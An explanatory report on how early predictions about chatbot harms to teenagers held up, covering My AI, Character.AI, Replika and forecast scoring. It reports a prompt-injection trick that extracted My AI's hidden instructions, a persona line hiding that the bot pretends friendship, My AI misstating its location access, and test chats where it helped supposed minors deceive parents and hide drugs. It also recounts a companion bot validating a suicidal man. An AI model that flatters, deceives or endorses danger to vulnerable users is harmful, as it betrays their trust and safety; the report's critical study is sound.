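# How Well Early Predictions About Chatbot Harms to Young Users Held Up

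## Chatbots and teenagers in 2023

The first chatbot, ELIZA, dates from the 1960s, but chatbots remained a curiosity for most people until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, teenagers could also talk to My AI inside the messaging app Snapchat, millions of invented characters on Character.AI, and celebrity lookalikes on Meta's apps. Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend, had been available since 2017.

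In 2022 and 2023, researchers, campaigners, senators, journalists and forum writers predicted what would happen when young people took their troubles to chatbots. Some expected serious harm, some expected comfort for lonely teenagers, and some expected little effect either way. Three years of use have since produced surveys, court files and research that partly show whether they were right.

One important activity is confiding, which means telling a chatbot personal troubles or asking it for emotional support or personal advice. For example, a pupil who asks a chatbot whether to tell a parent about a bully is confiding, but one who asks for help with an essay is not.

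### How a chatbot of that time worked

ChatGPT and its rivals used large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) describes the models this way and acknowledges that the most likely next words may be false. When a user writes about a break-up, the model produces the kind of words that tend to follow such messages in its training text. This process does not check whether the user's story is true or what the user does after reading the reply.

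A model trained only to predict text converses poorly, so OpenAI also tuned ChatGPT on human judgements, as it explained in the post that launched the chatbot (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The model then produced several replies to the same message, and trainers ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scores a reply roughly as a trainer would. The company then adjusted the chatbot over several rounds so that its replies scored higher.

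This method trains the model to give whatever kind of answer the trainers like. According to the launch post, ChatGPT was wordy because trainers preferred long answers that looked comprehensive. A preference for agreement would affect the model in the same way. People generally enjoy hearing that they are right, and if trainers rank replies that side with the user even slightly above replies that question the user, the tuned model will side with users too often. A chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users whatever they say is called sycophancy.

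The launch post does not discuss sycophancy, and the method can also discourage it, since trainers are free to mark flattery down. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as able to "challenge incorrect premises". How agreeable a particular chatbot was would have depended on who did the ranking and what the company asked them to value. *My AI*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for children, calls the chatbot that Snapchat offered to teenagers "always available, encouraging, and quick to agree with what it is told".

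A more direct cause of My AI's friendliness was the persona that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, wrote for it. A persona is the character a chatbot plays, and companies created one by writing hidden instructions that the software gives the model before the user's first message. David An, a mathematics student at the University of Illinois, got My AI to print its instructions by telling it to ignore them and then asking for the first lines, a trick known as prompt injection. *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location* (Kahn and Robison, 2023) reports that Snap had told the model to act as a "kind, smart, and creative friend", to keep most answers to a sentence or two and to use emojis sparingly. *The Snapchat My AI prompt* (Thompson, 2023) includes a copy of the instructions, about 478 words long, with a line that forbids the chatbot to tell users that it is pretending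 to be their friend.

Snap added some restrictions of its own, but those few hundred words were much of what turned a general model into a virtual friend. Any other company with access to such a model could do the same at almost no cost.

Snap gave the model behind My AI each user's city and told it not to mention the location unless it was relevant. My AI then told users that it had no access to their location, yet it directed one of them to the nearest McDonald's. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, told Kahn and Robison that this was not a lie, because lying requires intent and the program only strings together likely words. Aitken still thought it reasonable to expect accurate answers about privacy settings. Kahn and Robison also write that companies had little commercial reason to remind users that a chatbot understands nothing, because doing so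 would spoil the illusion of talking to a friend.

Chatbots in 2023 had short memories. For each reply, the software gave the model its hidden instructions and only the recent part of the conversation. On Character.AI the limit was about 20 messages, according to the fan-written wiki Fanlore, which also records complaints that characters became incoherent as a chat went on. A new chat generally started from nothing, so a user who described a bad week on Monday might find no trace of it in a new chat on Thursday. Snap, however, stored conversations with My AI, and by June 2023 it was using them to sort users into categories for advertisers.

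### The products and their age rules

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot sold for many tasks, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini (called Bard in 2023). A companion chatbot plays a lasting character and is sold for friendship, romance or role-play; Character.AI and Replika are the usual examples. The terms describe how companies sold their products, but their uses overlapped. Users could confide in ChatGPT, and Character.AI's characters included an English teacher who helped with grammar.

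ChatGPT was free from the start, but its first terms required users to be at least 18, according to *Can Students Use ChatGPT?*, a blog post from eSpark Learning, which sells school software. By 14 March 2023 OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) had set the minimum age at 13, with a parent's or guardian's permission required for anyone under 18. In April OpenAI said it was looking into ways to verify ages. In November a spokesman confirmed to Young (2023), in *Teens Need Parent Permission to Use ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT did not check whether users aged 13 to 17 had permission. A school technology chief in Mississippi had not seen another platform in eighteen years that required "such a bizarre consent letter". Google kept Bard closed to under-18s until 16 November 2023, when it opened the chatbot to teenagers aged 13 and over with extra safeguards.

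Snap released My AI on 27 February 2023 to subscribers to Snapchat+, which cost $3.99 a month. In the launch notice, *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), Snap apologised in advance for the chatbot's "many deficiencies". It also asked users not to share secrets with the chatbot or rely on it for advice, although the company had instructed the chatbot to be their friend.

On 19 April Snap extended My AI to all of its 750 million monthly users. It pinned the chatbot above their conversations with friends in the chat tab (Fortune, 2023). Waite (2023) pointed out in *Snapchat’s new ‘virtual friend’ is a Black Mirror episode waiting to happen* that only paying subscribers could unpin it. Teenagers with free accounts therefore had the chatbot at the top of their chats whether or not they wanted it.

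Snapchat's minimum age was 13. Snap's *SPS 2023* (2023) announced that My AI would now take account of a user's age, based on the birth date on the account, and that Snap would add tools to let parents see whether and how often their children used it. A child who had given a false birth date would get the replies meant for an older user. Snap also said that 99.5% of My AI's replies followed its community guidelines. By June people had sent My AI over 10 billion messages. If each drew one reply and the rate held throughout, some 50 million replies broke the guidelines, though many of the breaches may have been trivial.

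It is unclear how many American teenagers this reached. Fortune reported that 90% of Americans aged 13 to 24 used Snapchat, while a Pew Research Center survey from the same year found that 60% of American teenagers did. These figures can't both be right, because even if every American aged 18 to 24 had used Snapchat, a 60% share among 13- to 17-year-olds would bring the average down to about 83%. On either figure, no other company had placed a chatbot so prominently among teenagers' conversations with each other.

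Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in November 2021 and opened the service to the public in September 2022. Users could talk to imitations of Albert Einstein, Donald Trump or Sherlock Holmes, or create their own characters. *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, a Spokesman-Review article from the service's first weeks, reported that each chat had a reminder at the top that everything the characters said was made up. In 2023 Quartz reported that there were 18 million characters, including a psychologist who could "provide support". By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars, although it had no revenue, according to Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, written when the company failed in October 2026.

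Apple's App Store rated Character.AI for ages 12 and up in 2023, according to a mother who testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) and whose son downloaded the app that year. A court order published by Law360 gives the same rating until August 2024, based on the complaint in a lawsuit against the company. A later version of the company's terms, reproduced by ConductAtlas, bars anyone under 13, or under 16 in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. If the 2023 terms set the same age limits, the store rated the app as suitable for children whom the company's rules excluded.

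Replika gave each user one customised companion, which could act as "a confidant, therapist, romantic partner, or mentor", according to EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board. Its maker, Luka, promoted it as good for emotional wellbeing, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Its age rules were inconsistent. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes an app aimed at people aged 17 and over whose terms barred only under-13s. Mondaq adds that the terms required a parent's authorisation for users under 18, and that the company told regulators minors were not among its intended users. These rules had little practical effect, because users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender to sign up. When testers told Replika that they were minors, the conversation carried on. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the service to stop operating in Italy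 in February 2023, citing risks to children.

In the autumn of 2023, Meta, which owns Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, also launched AI characters that teenagers could talk to. They used the faces of 28 real people, including Kendall Jenner (as "Billie") and Tom Brady (as "Bru"). Meta's spokesman told Sternlicht (2023), in *Parents and therapists worried about teen social media addiction*, that the company was adding visible markers so that teenagers would know they were talking to an AI, and would alert parents the first time their child spoke to a character. Elizabeth Adams, a child psychiatrist who runs a company that makes an AI reading coach, asked her nine-year-old daughter why Jenner's character had a different name. The girl guessed that Jenner was famous and didn't want people to know it was her. This is one child's answer, and she was below the usual age for these apps, but it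 shows that young users may not understand an "AI" label the way the adults who added it do.

### What anyone knew about teenagers' use

By the end of 2023, it was clear that many teenagers had tried a chatbot, but no one knew how many had confided in one.

In a survey by the financial research firm Piper Sandler, which Young cites, 40% of teenagers said they had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) reports a finding by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that 72% of online 13- to 17-year-olds in Britain had used My AI by June 2023, about two months after it became free. The paper also contains some of the very few data on minors from the period. The three researchers, from KU Leuven in Belgium, surveyed 303 pupils at five secondary schools in August and September 2023. The pupils' average age was nearly 16,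 and about 70% had sent My AI at least one message.

The Leuven team also asked those pupils how often they felt various emotions after a chat, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Positive feelings such as happiness and inspiration averaged 2.04, and negative ones such as distress and nervousness averaged 1.58. Younger pupils were more likely to have used My AI and reported more positive feelings. My AI seems to have had little emotional effect on most of these teenagers, but averages can hide a few pupils who reacted strongly. The questions also did not distinguish pupils who had asked for a joke from those who had described a panic attack. The pupils rated their families' social standing fairly high, at an average of 7.35 out of 10. The results were published only in May 2025, too late to inform predictions made in 2023.

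Vanhoffelen and colleagues note a "notable lack of research" into which adolescents start using such chatbots. The sources they cite to show that teenagers discuss personal problems with chatbots all date from 2024. So anyone who made confident claims in the spring of 2023 about minors confiding in chatbots was relying on something else, such as the products' design, experience with social media, or the replies adults received when they posed as teenagers.

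The companies were better placed because they had access to the conversations themselves. Snap's *Early Insights on My AI*, from June 2023, reports over 150 million users, and its figures work out to roughly 67 messages each. The popular topics it lists include cars in 65 million conversations, pets in over 25 million and pizza in nearly 8 million, but not loneliness, family quarrels or low mood. Perhaps few people raised those subjects, but Snap also had good reason to feature topics that would interest advertisers, since the post went on to explain what the chats could do for them. Snap also didn't break the figures down by age.

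Teenagers had reported high levels of sadness and anxiety since the pandemic, and researchers disagreed about how much of it to blame on social media. In the autumn of 2023, a few weeks after the celebrity characters appeared, 42 American states sued Meta, alleging, as Sternlicht reported, that the company had built its apps to get children hooked. Meta called a comparison with tobacco "absurd". Many of the people who now turned their attention to chatbots had already taken a side in the dispute over social media.

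## What was predicted, and by whom

Most of what people wrote in 2022 and 2023 about chatbots and young users warned that something bad could happen, without giving a date, a probability or a way to check the claim. Only a handful of predictions from those years come close to being forecasts, which have a date and ideally a probability, so that someone can later mark them true or false. None of that handful is specifically about minors.

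### Bad advice and a first death

Researchers had listed many of the dangers before ChatGPT existed. In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which set out 21 risks. They included poor medical or legal advice, users relying too much on a program because it seems human, and companies exploiting this trust to manipulate people. A list that long is likely to include whatever later goes wrong, so the paper deserves less credit as a prediction than as a survey of possible harms. But it does show that people could anticipate over-trust without seeing teenagers use My AI.

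Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, made a more specific prediction in *The Dark Risk of Large Language Models*. He wrote the piece in August 2022 for *WIRED* magazine's list of predictions for 2023, and it appeared on 29 December. Marcus expected 2023 to bring the first death publicly tied to a chatbot, perhaps a suicide. He also expected product liability suits to come only after the harm was done. He gave no probability, but he specified a year and an event that newspapers would report. His prediction covered users of any age.

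Marcus had warned that causation would be unclear, so his claim is best read as predicting a "linked death", meaning one that a family member, a journalist or someone in a court filing publicly connects to a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot caused it. By early April 2023, one such death had been reported, that of a married man in Belgium.

In a post about that case, Marcus also predicted that more such incidents would happen, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands", though he didn't say by when. His reasons were that companies were releasing chatbots very quickly under almost no rules, that people grew intimate with them, and that the programs did not grasp human psychology. He expected chatbots to give some good advice along with a lot of incompetent advice. He said only that there was an argument for not giving unaccompanied minors access until chatbots were more reliable. He also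 thought misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs would probably do more damage to society than bad medical and psychiatric advice.

### Adults posing as teenagers

Much of the alarm about minors came from two test accounts, on which adults posed as teenagers to see how a chatbot would reply. Both tests took place within about two weeks of My AI's launch.

Aza Raskin ran the first test. He and Tristan Harris worked at the Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns against harmful product design, and they presented the results in a talk to invited leaders on 9 March 2023. The group released the talk as a podcast later that month (Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023)). Writing as a 13-year-old girl, Raskin told My AI that she had met someone on Snapchat who was 18 years older, and the chatbot replied that this was great. She said he was taking her out of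 state on a surprise trip and that she would turn 13 while they were away, which would have made her 12 at the time. My AI called that "really cool". When she mentioned having sex for the first time, it advised her to wait until she was ready and to practise safe sex, and then suggested candles or music.

Harris (2023) added in a tweet the next day that My AI had told the girl how to lie to her parents about the trip. In a separate exchange, it had explained how a child could cover up a bruise before a visit from child protection officers. Harris blamed competition, arguing that any platform that left AI out of its products would lose users to one that included it. He also argued that fixes would not solve the problem, since nobody could screen every kind of conversation a 13-year-old might have. My AI then had only about two million paying users, but Harris wrote that "we can see where this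 is going". Snap opened it to everyone less than six weeks later.

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, published the second test on 14 March. He posed as a 15-year-old boy planning a party, and My AI told him how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis. When he wrote that his parents wanted him to delete Snapchat, it suggested moving the app to a device they didn't know about. Mind Matters (2023) quotes Fowler's conclusion that companies were using young people as "guinea pigs" for a technology they could not control.

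These were a few conversations that adults had steered and chosen to publish, so they can't show how often a real teenager would get such a reply, or act on it. But when Raskin described a child in danger, the chatbot failed to recognize the danger, and he needed no technical trick like the one that exposed My AI's hidden instructions.

On 21 March, Senator Michael Bennet (2023) described both tests in a letter to the chief executives of OpenAI, Snap, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. He added an example from Marcus's *WIRED* article, in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had encouraged suicide in an exchange with a research account. He expected chatbots to do more harm to teenagers than to adults because young people are more impressionable and impulsive and find it harder to tell fact from fiction, and because many of them were already unwell when chatbots arrived. He cited a government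 survey in which 57% of American teenage girls said they had felt persistently sad or hopeless in 2021.

Bennet warned in general terms that it was "not difficult to see the risk". His questions to the companies were more concrete. He asked each one to say by 28 April whether it had assessed the potential harms to younger users before release, and how many of its safety staff worked on issues specific to those users.

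### What clinicians expected

By the start of May 2023, Snapchat's My AI had been free for less than two weeks and parents were complaining. A George Washington University notice, *Parents and Users Voice Concern Over Snapchat’s New AI Bot* (2023), quotes a CNN report describing bad reviews, "creepy" exchanges and anger that users could not remove the chatbot from their feed. Reporters asked clinicians for their views.

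In Fanatical Futurist (2023), Alexandra Hamlet, a clinical psychologist in New York, gave the most detailed account of how harm might happen. She worried about confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. A teenager in a low mood might seek out a conversation they knew would make them feel worse, and repeated conversations like this could wear down their sense of worth. Hamlet thought this could happen even if the teenager knew they were talking to a program, so a label saying "AI" would do little to prevent it.

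Zachary Ginder, a psychological consultant in California, told Fox News he was more concerned about false information. My AI used the same technology as ChatGPT, which had given him inaccurate and sometimes invented answers. He feared that such answers would sound clinically authoritative and lead families to the wrong assessments and treatments. Colleagues in southern California had told him that inaccurate self-diagnosis was already rising because of AI or social media, but this was hearsay and did not separate the two causes. Ginder also thought younger users might struggle to tell whether they were talking to a person.

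In the same article, Ryan Sultan, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, predicted that as the technology improved, an AI might become the main relationship in some people's lives. But some of his own young patients found My AI limited, about as useful as a web search, and others found it creepy or disliked giving a company details of their mental health. This is only one psychiatrist's account, but it reports the reactions of young people in treatment, whom the other warnings mostly discussed without firsthand accounts.

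Neither man opposed the idea outright. Ginder hoped that software could give people accurate information, detect worrying patterns in their language and help connect them to services when the United States was short of mental health workers. Snap in effect predicted that its safeguards would work when a spokeswoman told Fox News that My AI should detect sensitive subjects and point users to expert organisations.

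### Business incentives

Harris and Raskin also made a wider argument in their talk, one that did not depend on what My AI said to a fictional girl. Social media companies earn money by holding people's attention, and the two speakers expected the same pressure to push chatbot makers into a "race to intimacy". The winner would be the company whose chatbot held the closest place in a person's life. Harris asked the audience to imagine a 13-year-old whose friends stop replying at ten in the evening, while the AI pinned above them in the chat list will always answer. He said Replika was already competing this way and noted that nothing it did was illegal.

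Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also reasoned from social media when they set out four threats from AI in the *Atlantic* in May 2023. The third was that AI would make social media much more addictive for children and so speed up what Haidt called an "ongoing teen mental illness epidemic" in his summary, *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*.

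This claim requires both that AI makes social media more addictive and that more addictive social media makes teenagers mentally ill. The second part rests on Haidt's view that the move from flip phones to smartphones was a major cause of the rise in teenage mental illness since about 2012. Other researchers disputed that view. The claim does not cover teenagers who confide in ChatGPT but don't use social media. Haidt and Schmidt called the threats imminent but did not say how large a change they expected or by when. Their five remedies included an enforced minimum age of 16 for "internet adulthood".

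The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Will AI make us crazy?* (September 2023) also discussed AI against a background of existing distress, noting that suicide was the second leading cause of death among Americans aged 10 to 34. It cited the US Surgeon General's advisory from that May, which said social media might have benefits but warned of a "profound risk of harm" to children.

### The argument over chatbot romance

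In February 2023, *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (Sotala, 2023) made the fullest case for the other side. Kaj Sotala disclosed that he worked for a company making coaching chatbots for professional use. He began with reports from people who had grown attached to ChatGPT, Character.AI or Replika, including a man who credited his Replika with saving his marriage. He also took two objections seriously.

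One prediction was that people would settle for a chatbot and never look for a human partner, leaving them happier at first but worse off in the end. Sotala thought this reasonable but doubted that loneliness reliably drives people to find a partner, because some people are so lonely that they give up or so desperate that they put others off. A chatbot that eased the worst of the loneliness might make rejection less frightening and dating easier. He compared emotional needs to hunger, in that someone who has gone without food for a long time thinks of nothing else until they eat, and then moves on. He therefore suspected that what users called addiction was closer to the infatuation at the start of a relationship and would pass.

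The other objection was that a chatbot's sympathy is fake because the program understands nothing. Sotala answered that much of a good listener's value comes from helping the speaker put thoughts into words, which people can also do alone in a diary. He expected chatbots to end up alongside human relationships, much like pets or the imaginary characters that novelists talk to.

Sotala's essay doesn't discuss children. Its argument from hunger applies poorly to them because a 14-year-old, unlike an adult who has given up on dating, may not yet know what a human relationship is like. Sotala's claim that people would notice when a chatbot failed to meet a need also assumes a lot of self-knowledge.

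In the online discussion of the essay, a reader objected that companies would earn more by keeping users hooked than by encouraging them to find friends, citing Facebook as an example. Sotala replied that people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. He argued that chatbots have no such hold, so users could leave a manipulative one as easily as they change video games, and he expected the more wholesome products to win. He even thought the typical chatbot would soon be more therapeutic than the typical therapist. The two disagreed mainly about markets, particularly whether users would recognise a chatbot that was bad for them and leave it.

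Roman Leventov, another forum writer, rejected Sotala's arguments later in 2023. He was about 75% confident that unregulated growth of AI partners would be a huge blow to society, comparable to the damage he attributed to unregulated social media. He described a man aged 16 to 25 with little luck dating who tries an AI girlfriend because his friends say it is fun. The man stops looking for a partner, and when he tries again, real women seem distant and dull by comparison. Leventov thought this would happen often enough to reduce the number of couples and births. He wanted to bar anyone under 30 from signing up, except for some people with a clinical reason. He said he was not a psychologist and was relying on common sense, and he invited experts to rebut him.

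Leventov also listed features that he expected companion companies to offer within two or three years, with "very high probability". Users would be able to design a partner with a lifelike face, a distinctive personality and a natural voice that responded to the mood of the conversation. The partner would remember a user's troubles at work and ask about them weeks later, and would avoid reminding the user that it was an AI. He was less confident about live video, or a chatbot that noticed a user growing bored and changed its behaviour. He gave the 75% estimate for a claim that is very hard to check, since he did not say how to measure a huge blow. The list of features is much easier to check and has a deadline, but he gave no exact probability for it.

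### Others who expected benefits or little change

In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient and knowledgeable AI tutor, which would stay with them as they developed and offer a machine version of love. He set no date. His firm had led an investment in Character.AI that March.

Companion companies presented their products as a remedy for loneliness. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Hadero (2024) that a romantic relationship with an AI "can be a very powerful mental wellness tool". She said this in 2024, so it is evidence of how the company argued rather than an early prediction. Her "can" also leaves open how many users would benefit.

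Other people expected companies to fix problems as they arose. In the Fox Business article *Tech experts warn Snapchat's 'My AI' major 'misstep' has 'dangers ahead'*, Jessica Melugin, director of the Center for Technology & Innovation, said this was a time to let companies respond, even incorrectly, before asking Washington to regulate. Joseph Raczynski, a technology consultant quoted in the same article, saw dangers ahead but thought the technology was important and positive as long as people understood what they were getting into.

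*A chatbot that can advise teenagers how to hide pot and lose their virginity?* (The Irish Times, 13 May 2023) made the plainest prediction of little effect, that most teenagers would use My AI much like a search engine. The column also retold the Fowler and Raskin tests and called for My AI to be banned. The prediction and the call for a ban are compatible, because a product that most people use for trivia can still be dangerous for the few who bring it something serious.

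### Questions on forecasting sites

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold, two of the best-known forecasting sites, appears to have had a question in this period about chatbot harm to minors. The closest questions were about how many people would use such products, or about deaths at any age. Forecasting sites should be the best place to find real forecasts, because they ask users for numerical predictions on dated questions and written rules decide the answers.

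On Metaculus, a user called MaxR (2021) asked how many customers the most popular romantic AI companion would have before 2025. The question opened in May 2021, more than a year before Character.AI launched, and 83 forecasters gave a combined estimate of 5.84 million. In February 2025 the site marked the result ambiguous, so the accuracy of the estimate is unknown.

Traders on Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, bet on whether one American in a thousand, or about 350,000 people, would be using an AI therapist or coach every month in 2028. The market price has implied an 84% chance. According to commenters there, the blogger Scott Alexander had given 5% to the same question and 33% to a similar one about weekly conversations with a romantic companion. Some commenters suspected a typo. Others thought he meant an officially approved therapist, while they would count almost any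 coaching app. The gap between 5% and 84% may come largely from how people read the word "coach". One trader said people might take their problems to a general-purpose chatbot instead, which would make the users hard to count.

Another Manifold market, from May 2023, was titled *How many months until the first human commits suicide due to fears from AI?* It concerned dread of future AI and excluded harm from existing chatbots. After news of the death in Belgium, forum readers remarked that it might settle an already open Manifold question, so at least one trader had probably thought of asking about chatbot deaths in advance.

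### How such a collection can mislead

People remember predictions that came true. If 200 commentators each predict a different disaster and four of the disasters happen, someone who starts from those four disasters will find the four people who predicted them and miss the other 196. The four commentators will look like experts even if all 200 were guessing.

Marcus's forecast is on record from before the event, so it can't be dismissed as hindsight. Years later, in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, he called it one of his "darkest yet on-target predictions" and listed other warnings he thought had come true. He chose these examples himself, so a fair measure of his judgement would need all his predictions, including any he has had no reason to repeat.

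Besides the race to intimacy, Harris and Raskin's talk included two predictions that someone collecting only remarks about teenagers would leave out, and would think better of the speakers' foresight as a result. Raskin said that 2023 was the year when "all content-based verification breaks", so that nobody could trust a voice or a video. Faked voices did become a tool for fraud, but people and institutions went on relying on recordings after 2023. The speakers also said that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that computing power would decide later elections. It is hard to see what result would prove that wrong.

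Repetition makes the record look larger than it is. Bennet's letter relied on Marcus, Fowler and Harris. The Irish Times retold the two tests, and Mind Matters and Fast Company Middle East (*Snapchat’s AI could be the creepiest chatbot yet*) retold Fowler's. Six publications can therefore trace back to two adults who messaged the same chatbot in the same fortnight. Databases can add to the confusion. A monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, lists the doctors' warnings about My AI under 7 May 2023 (OECD's *Experts Warn Snapchat AI Chatbot Poses Mental Health Risks to Young Users* (2023)). It includes them because use of the chatbot had led to "concerns about harm", so a count of entries would mix worries with injuries.

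The hardest gap to fill in the record is the views of people who expected little effect, because many of them probably never wrote their views down. A psychologist who thought My AI harmless had little reason to write an article about it, and a reporter who got sensible answers from a test account would have had a weak story. Several of those who made hopeful predictions had products or investments to defend. The written record therefore probably contains more alarm and more salesmanship than the views informed people held at the time.

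### The claims by subject

The table leaves out general statements of concern. "None" means that the person gave neither a date nor a probability.

| Subject | Claim | Who, and when | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Most teenagers will use My AI much like a search engine | The Irish Times, May 2023 | None |
| Use | Every child will have a loving AI tutor | Andreessen, June 2023 | None |
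| Use | The largest romantic companion will have about 5.84 million users | Forecasters answering MaxR, 2021–2023 | Before 2025 |
| Use | At least 350,000 Americans will talk monthly to an AI therapist or coach | Manifold traders; Alexander | In 2028; 84% and 5% |
| Deaths | A first death will be publicly tied to a chatbot | Marcus, December 2022 | In 2023 |
| Deaths | More such incidents will follow, perhaps hundreds or thousands | Marcus, April 2023 | None |
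| Mechanism | Users will trust a program too much because it seems human | Weidinger and colleagues, December 2021 | None |
| Mechanism | Chatbots will give false or incompetent advice | Marcus, April 2023; Ginder in Fox News, spring 2023 | None |
| Mechanism | Chatbots will confirm the unhelpful beliefs of teenagers in a low mood | Hamlet in Fanatical Futurist, spring 2023 | None |
| Mechanism | Repairs will not cover every conversation a child might have | Harris, March 2023 | None |
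| Dependence | Companies will compete for the closest place in users' lives | Harris and Raskin, March 2023 | None |
| Dependence | An AI may become some people's main relationship | Sultan in Fox News, spring 2023 | None |
| Dependence | Infatuation will fade, and chatbots will sit beside human relationships | Sotala, February 2023 | None |
| Dependence | AI partners will have lifelike faces, natural voices and long memories | Leventov, 2023 | Two to three years; "very high probability" |
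| Dependence | Unregulated AI partners will be a huge blow to society | Leventov, 2023 | 75%, no date |
| Population mental health | AI will make social media more addictive and so worsen teenage mental illness | Haidt and Schmidt, May 2023 | "Imminent" |
| Regulation | Product liability suits will come only after the harm | Marcus, December 2022 | None |
| Regulation | AI partners will be hard to regulate once millions use them | Leventov, 2023 | None |
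| Regulation | Companies will respond to problems as they arise | Melugin in Fox Business, spring 2023 | None |

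## How to score a warning

Few of these predictions came with a date or a probability. Before checking what happened, a scorer therefore has to decide whether a statement is a forecast at all, write a rule for what would make it true, choose how strong the link between chatbot and harm must be, and set a deadline.

### From warning to forecast

No later event could prove Senator Bennet's warning false, because a risk can be real even if nobody is hurt. Marcus's prediction for 2023 is a forecast, because a year without a death publicly tied to a chatbot would have proved him wrong.

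A warning can be worth making even if nobody can score it. Suppose Snap changed My AI because of Raskin's test, and a 13-year-old then got sensible advice instead of a suggestion about candles. The harm Raskin feared would never appear in any record, but he would still have been right to speak up. Such a warning should be left unscored rather than given a bad score.

For a more definite score, the scorer needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for these rules. They must define every key term, give an exact date and exact numerical thresholds, and prevent an odd technicality from deciding the result. Leventov's claim that AI partners would be a huge blow to society doesn't meet the first requirement, because it doesn't define "huge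 blow". A scorer could substitute something measurable, such as a 10% fall in marriages by 2035, but Leventov never assigned a 75% probability to that.

Leventov's warning should be scored "not resolvable". *CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models find information, has a strict rule for when to give this verdict. The model that checks the outcomes must not answer yes or no if the criteria are unclear or the evidence is only indirect.

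Other claims are too easy to satisfy. Harris predicted that repairs would not cover every conversation a child might have, so a single bad reply would prove him right. Melugin expected companies to respond to problems as they arose, a claim that one software update would satisfy. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" like these among the common ways a question misses the uncertainty its writer cared about. A scorer who tightens one side's claim should also tighten the other's. For example, a scorer who requires Harris to show that bad replies stayed common after the repairs should also require Melugin to show that the repairs worked.

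Writing criteria after the fact is risky because the scorer already knows which side each wording would favor. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish of cultured meat for under $100. By late 2021 the meanings of "regularly sell" and "restaurant" were still unclear, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute and tighten the terms. The people who made predictions about chatbots never agreed on an arbiter. The nearest substitute is to write the criteria from the original text alone and ask whether someone who disagreed with the prediction would have accepted them at the time.

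Forecasters disagree about how literally to interpret a question. The forum discussion *Systematizing epistemics* contrasts writing every detail in advance with stating broad principles and settling details as they arise. For old predictions, it is usually safer to score the literal wording, since intentions are easier to reinterpret than words.

### Four grades of link

Newspapers use "tied to", "linked to", "led to" and "caused" almost interchangeably, though these terms imply very different amounts of evidence. This report uses four grades to distinguish them.

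| Grade | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| 1. Use | The person used a chatbot before the harm |
| 2. Words on record | The conversation survives, and the chatbot's replies bear on the harm |
| 3. Expert judgement | People with relevant expertise judge that the chatbot contributed |
| 4. Formal finding | A court or a study finds that the chatbot caused the harm |

A death may be linked to a chatbot only because the person used one. The conversation is much better evidence, because it can show whether the chatbot urged the person to get help or agreed that life was hopeless.

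A court decides one person's case, while a study may find that a product raises the risk for a group without identifying anyone it killed. Neither a lawsuit that alleges causation nor a settlement is a formal finding. By 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to a summary of court files on an app maker's website (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*).

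The standard is high, but cases involving other digital products have met it. Panchal (2026), in *5 Key Facts on Adolescent Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders*, mentions a jury that held large social media platforms responsible for harming an adolescent's mental health through addictive design. In Britain, Gritt (2025), in a *Prevention of future deaths report*, examined the death of a young person who had visited a particular website. According to the copy on InquestIQ, the coroner concluded that the site had probably reinforced the decision and so "contributed to causing" the death. An official's concern is weaker evidence than such a finding. Patient Safety Learning (2026) quotes another British coroner, who told an inquest he was worried about ChatGPT but felt unable to act.

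### The Belgian case

On 28 March 2023, La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) made public the death that Marcus counted as fulfilling his prediction. The Belgian newspaper called the man Pierre and his widow Claire to protect the family. Pierre was in his thirties, had two young children and worked as a health researcher. Over about two years he had become obsessed with climate change and had withdrawn from the people around him. For the last six weeks of his life he talked morning and evening with "Eliza", a character on the companion app Chai.

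That settles the question of use. The chatbot's words are also on record, because Claire found the conversations on Pierre's computer and phone and La Libre read them. The chatbot went along with his reasoning almost every time and never contradicted him. It told him that his wife and children were dead, and that it felt he loved it more than he loved Claire. When he shared suicidal thoughts, it did not try to dissuade him, according to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*. The record's weakness is that the public knows most of it only through one newspaper's summary.

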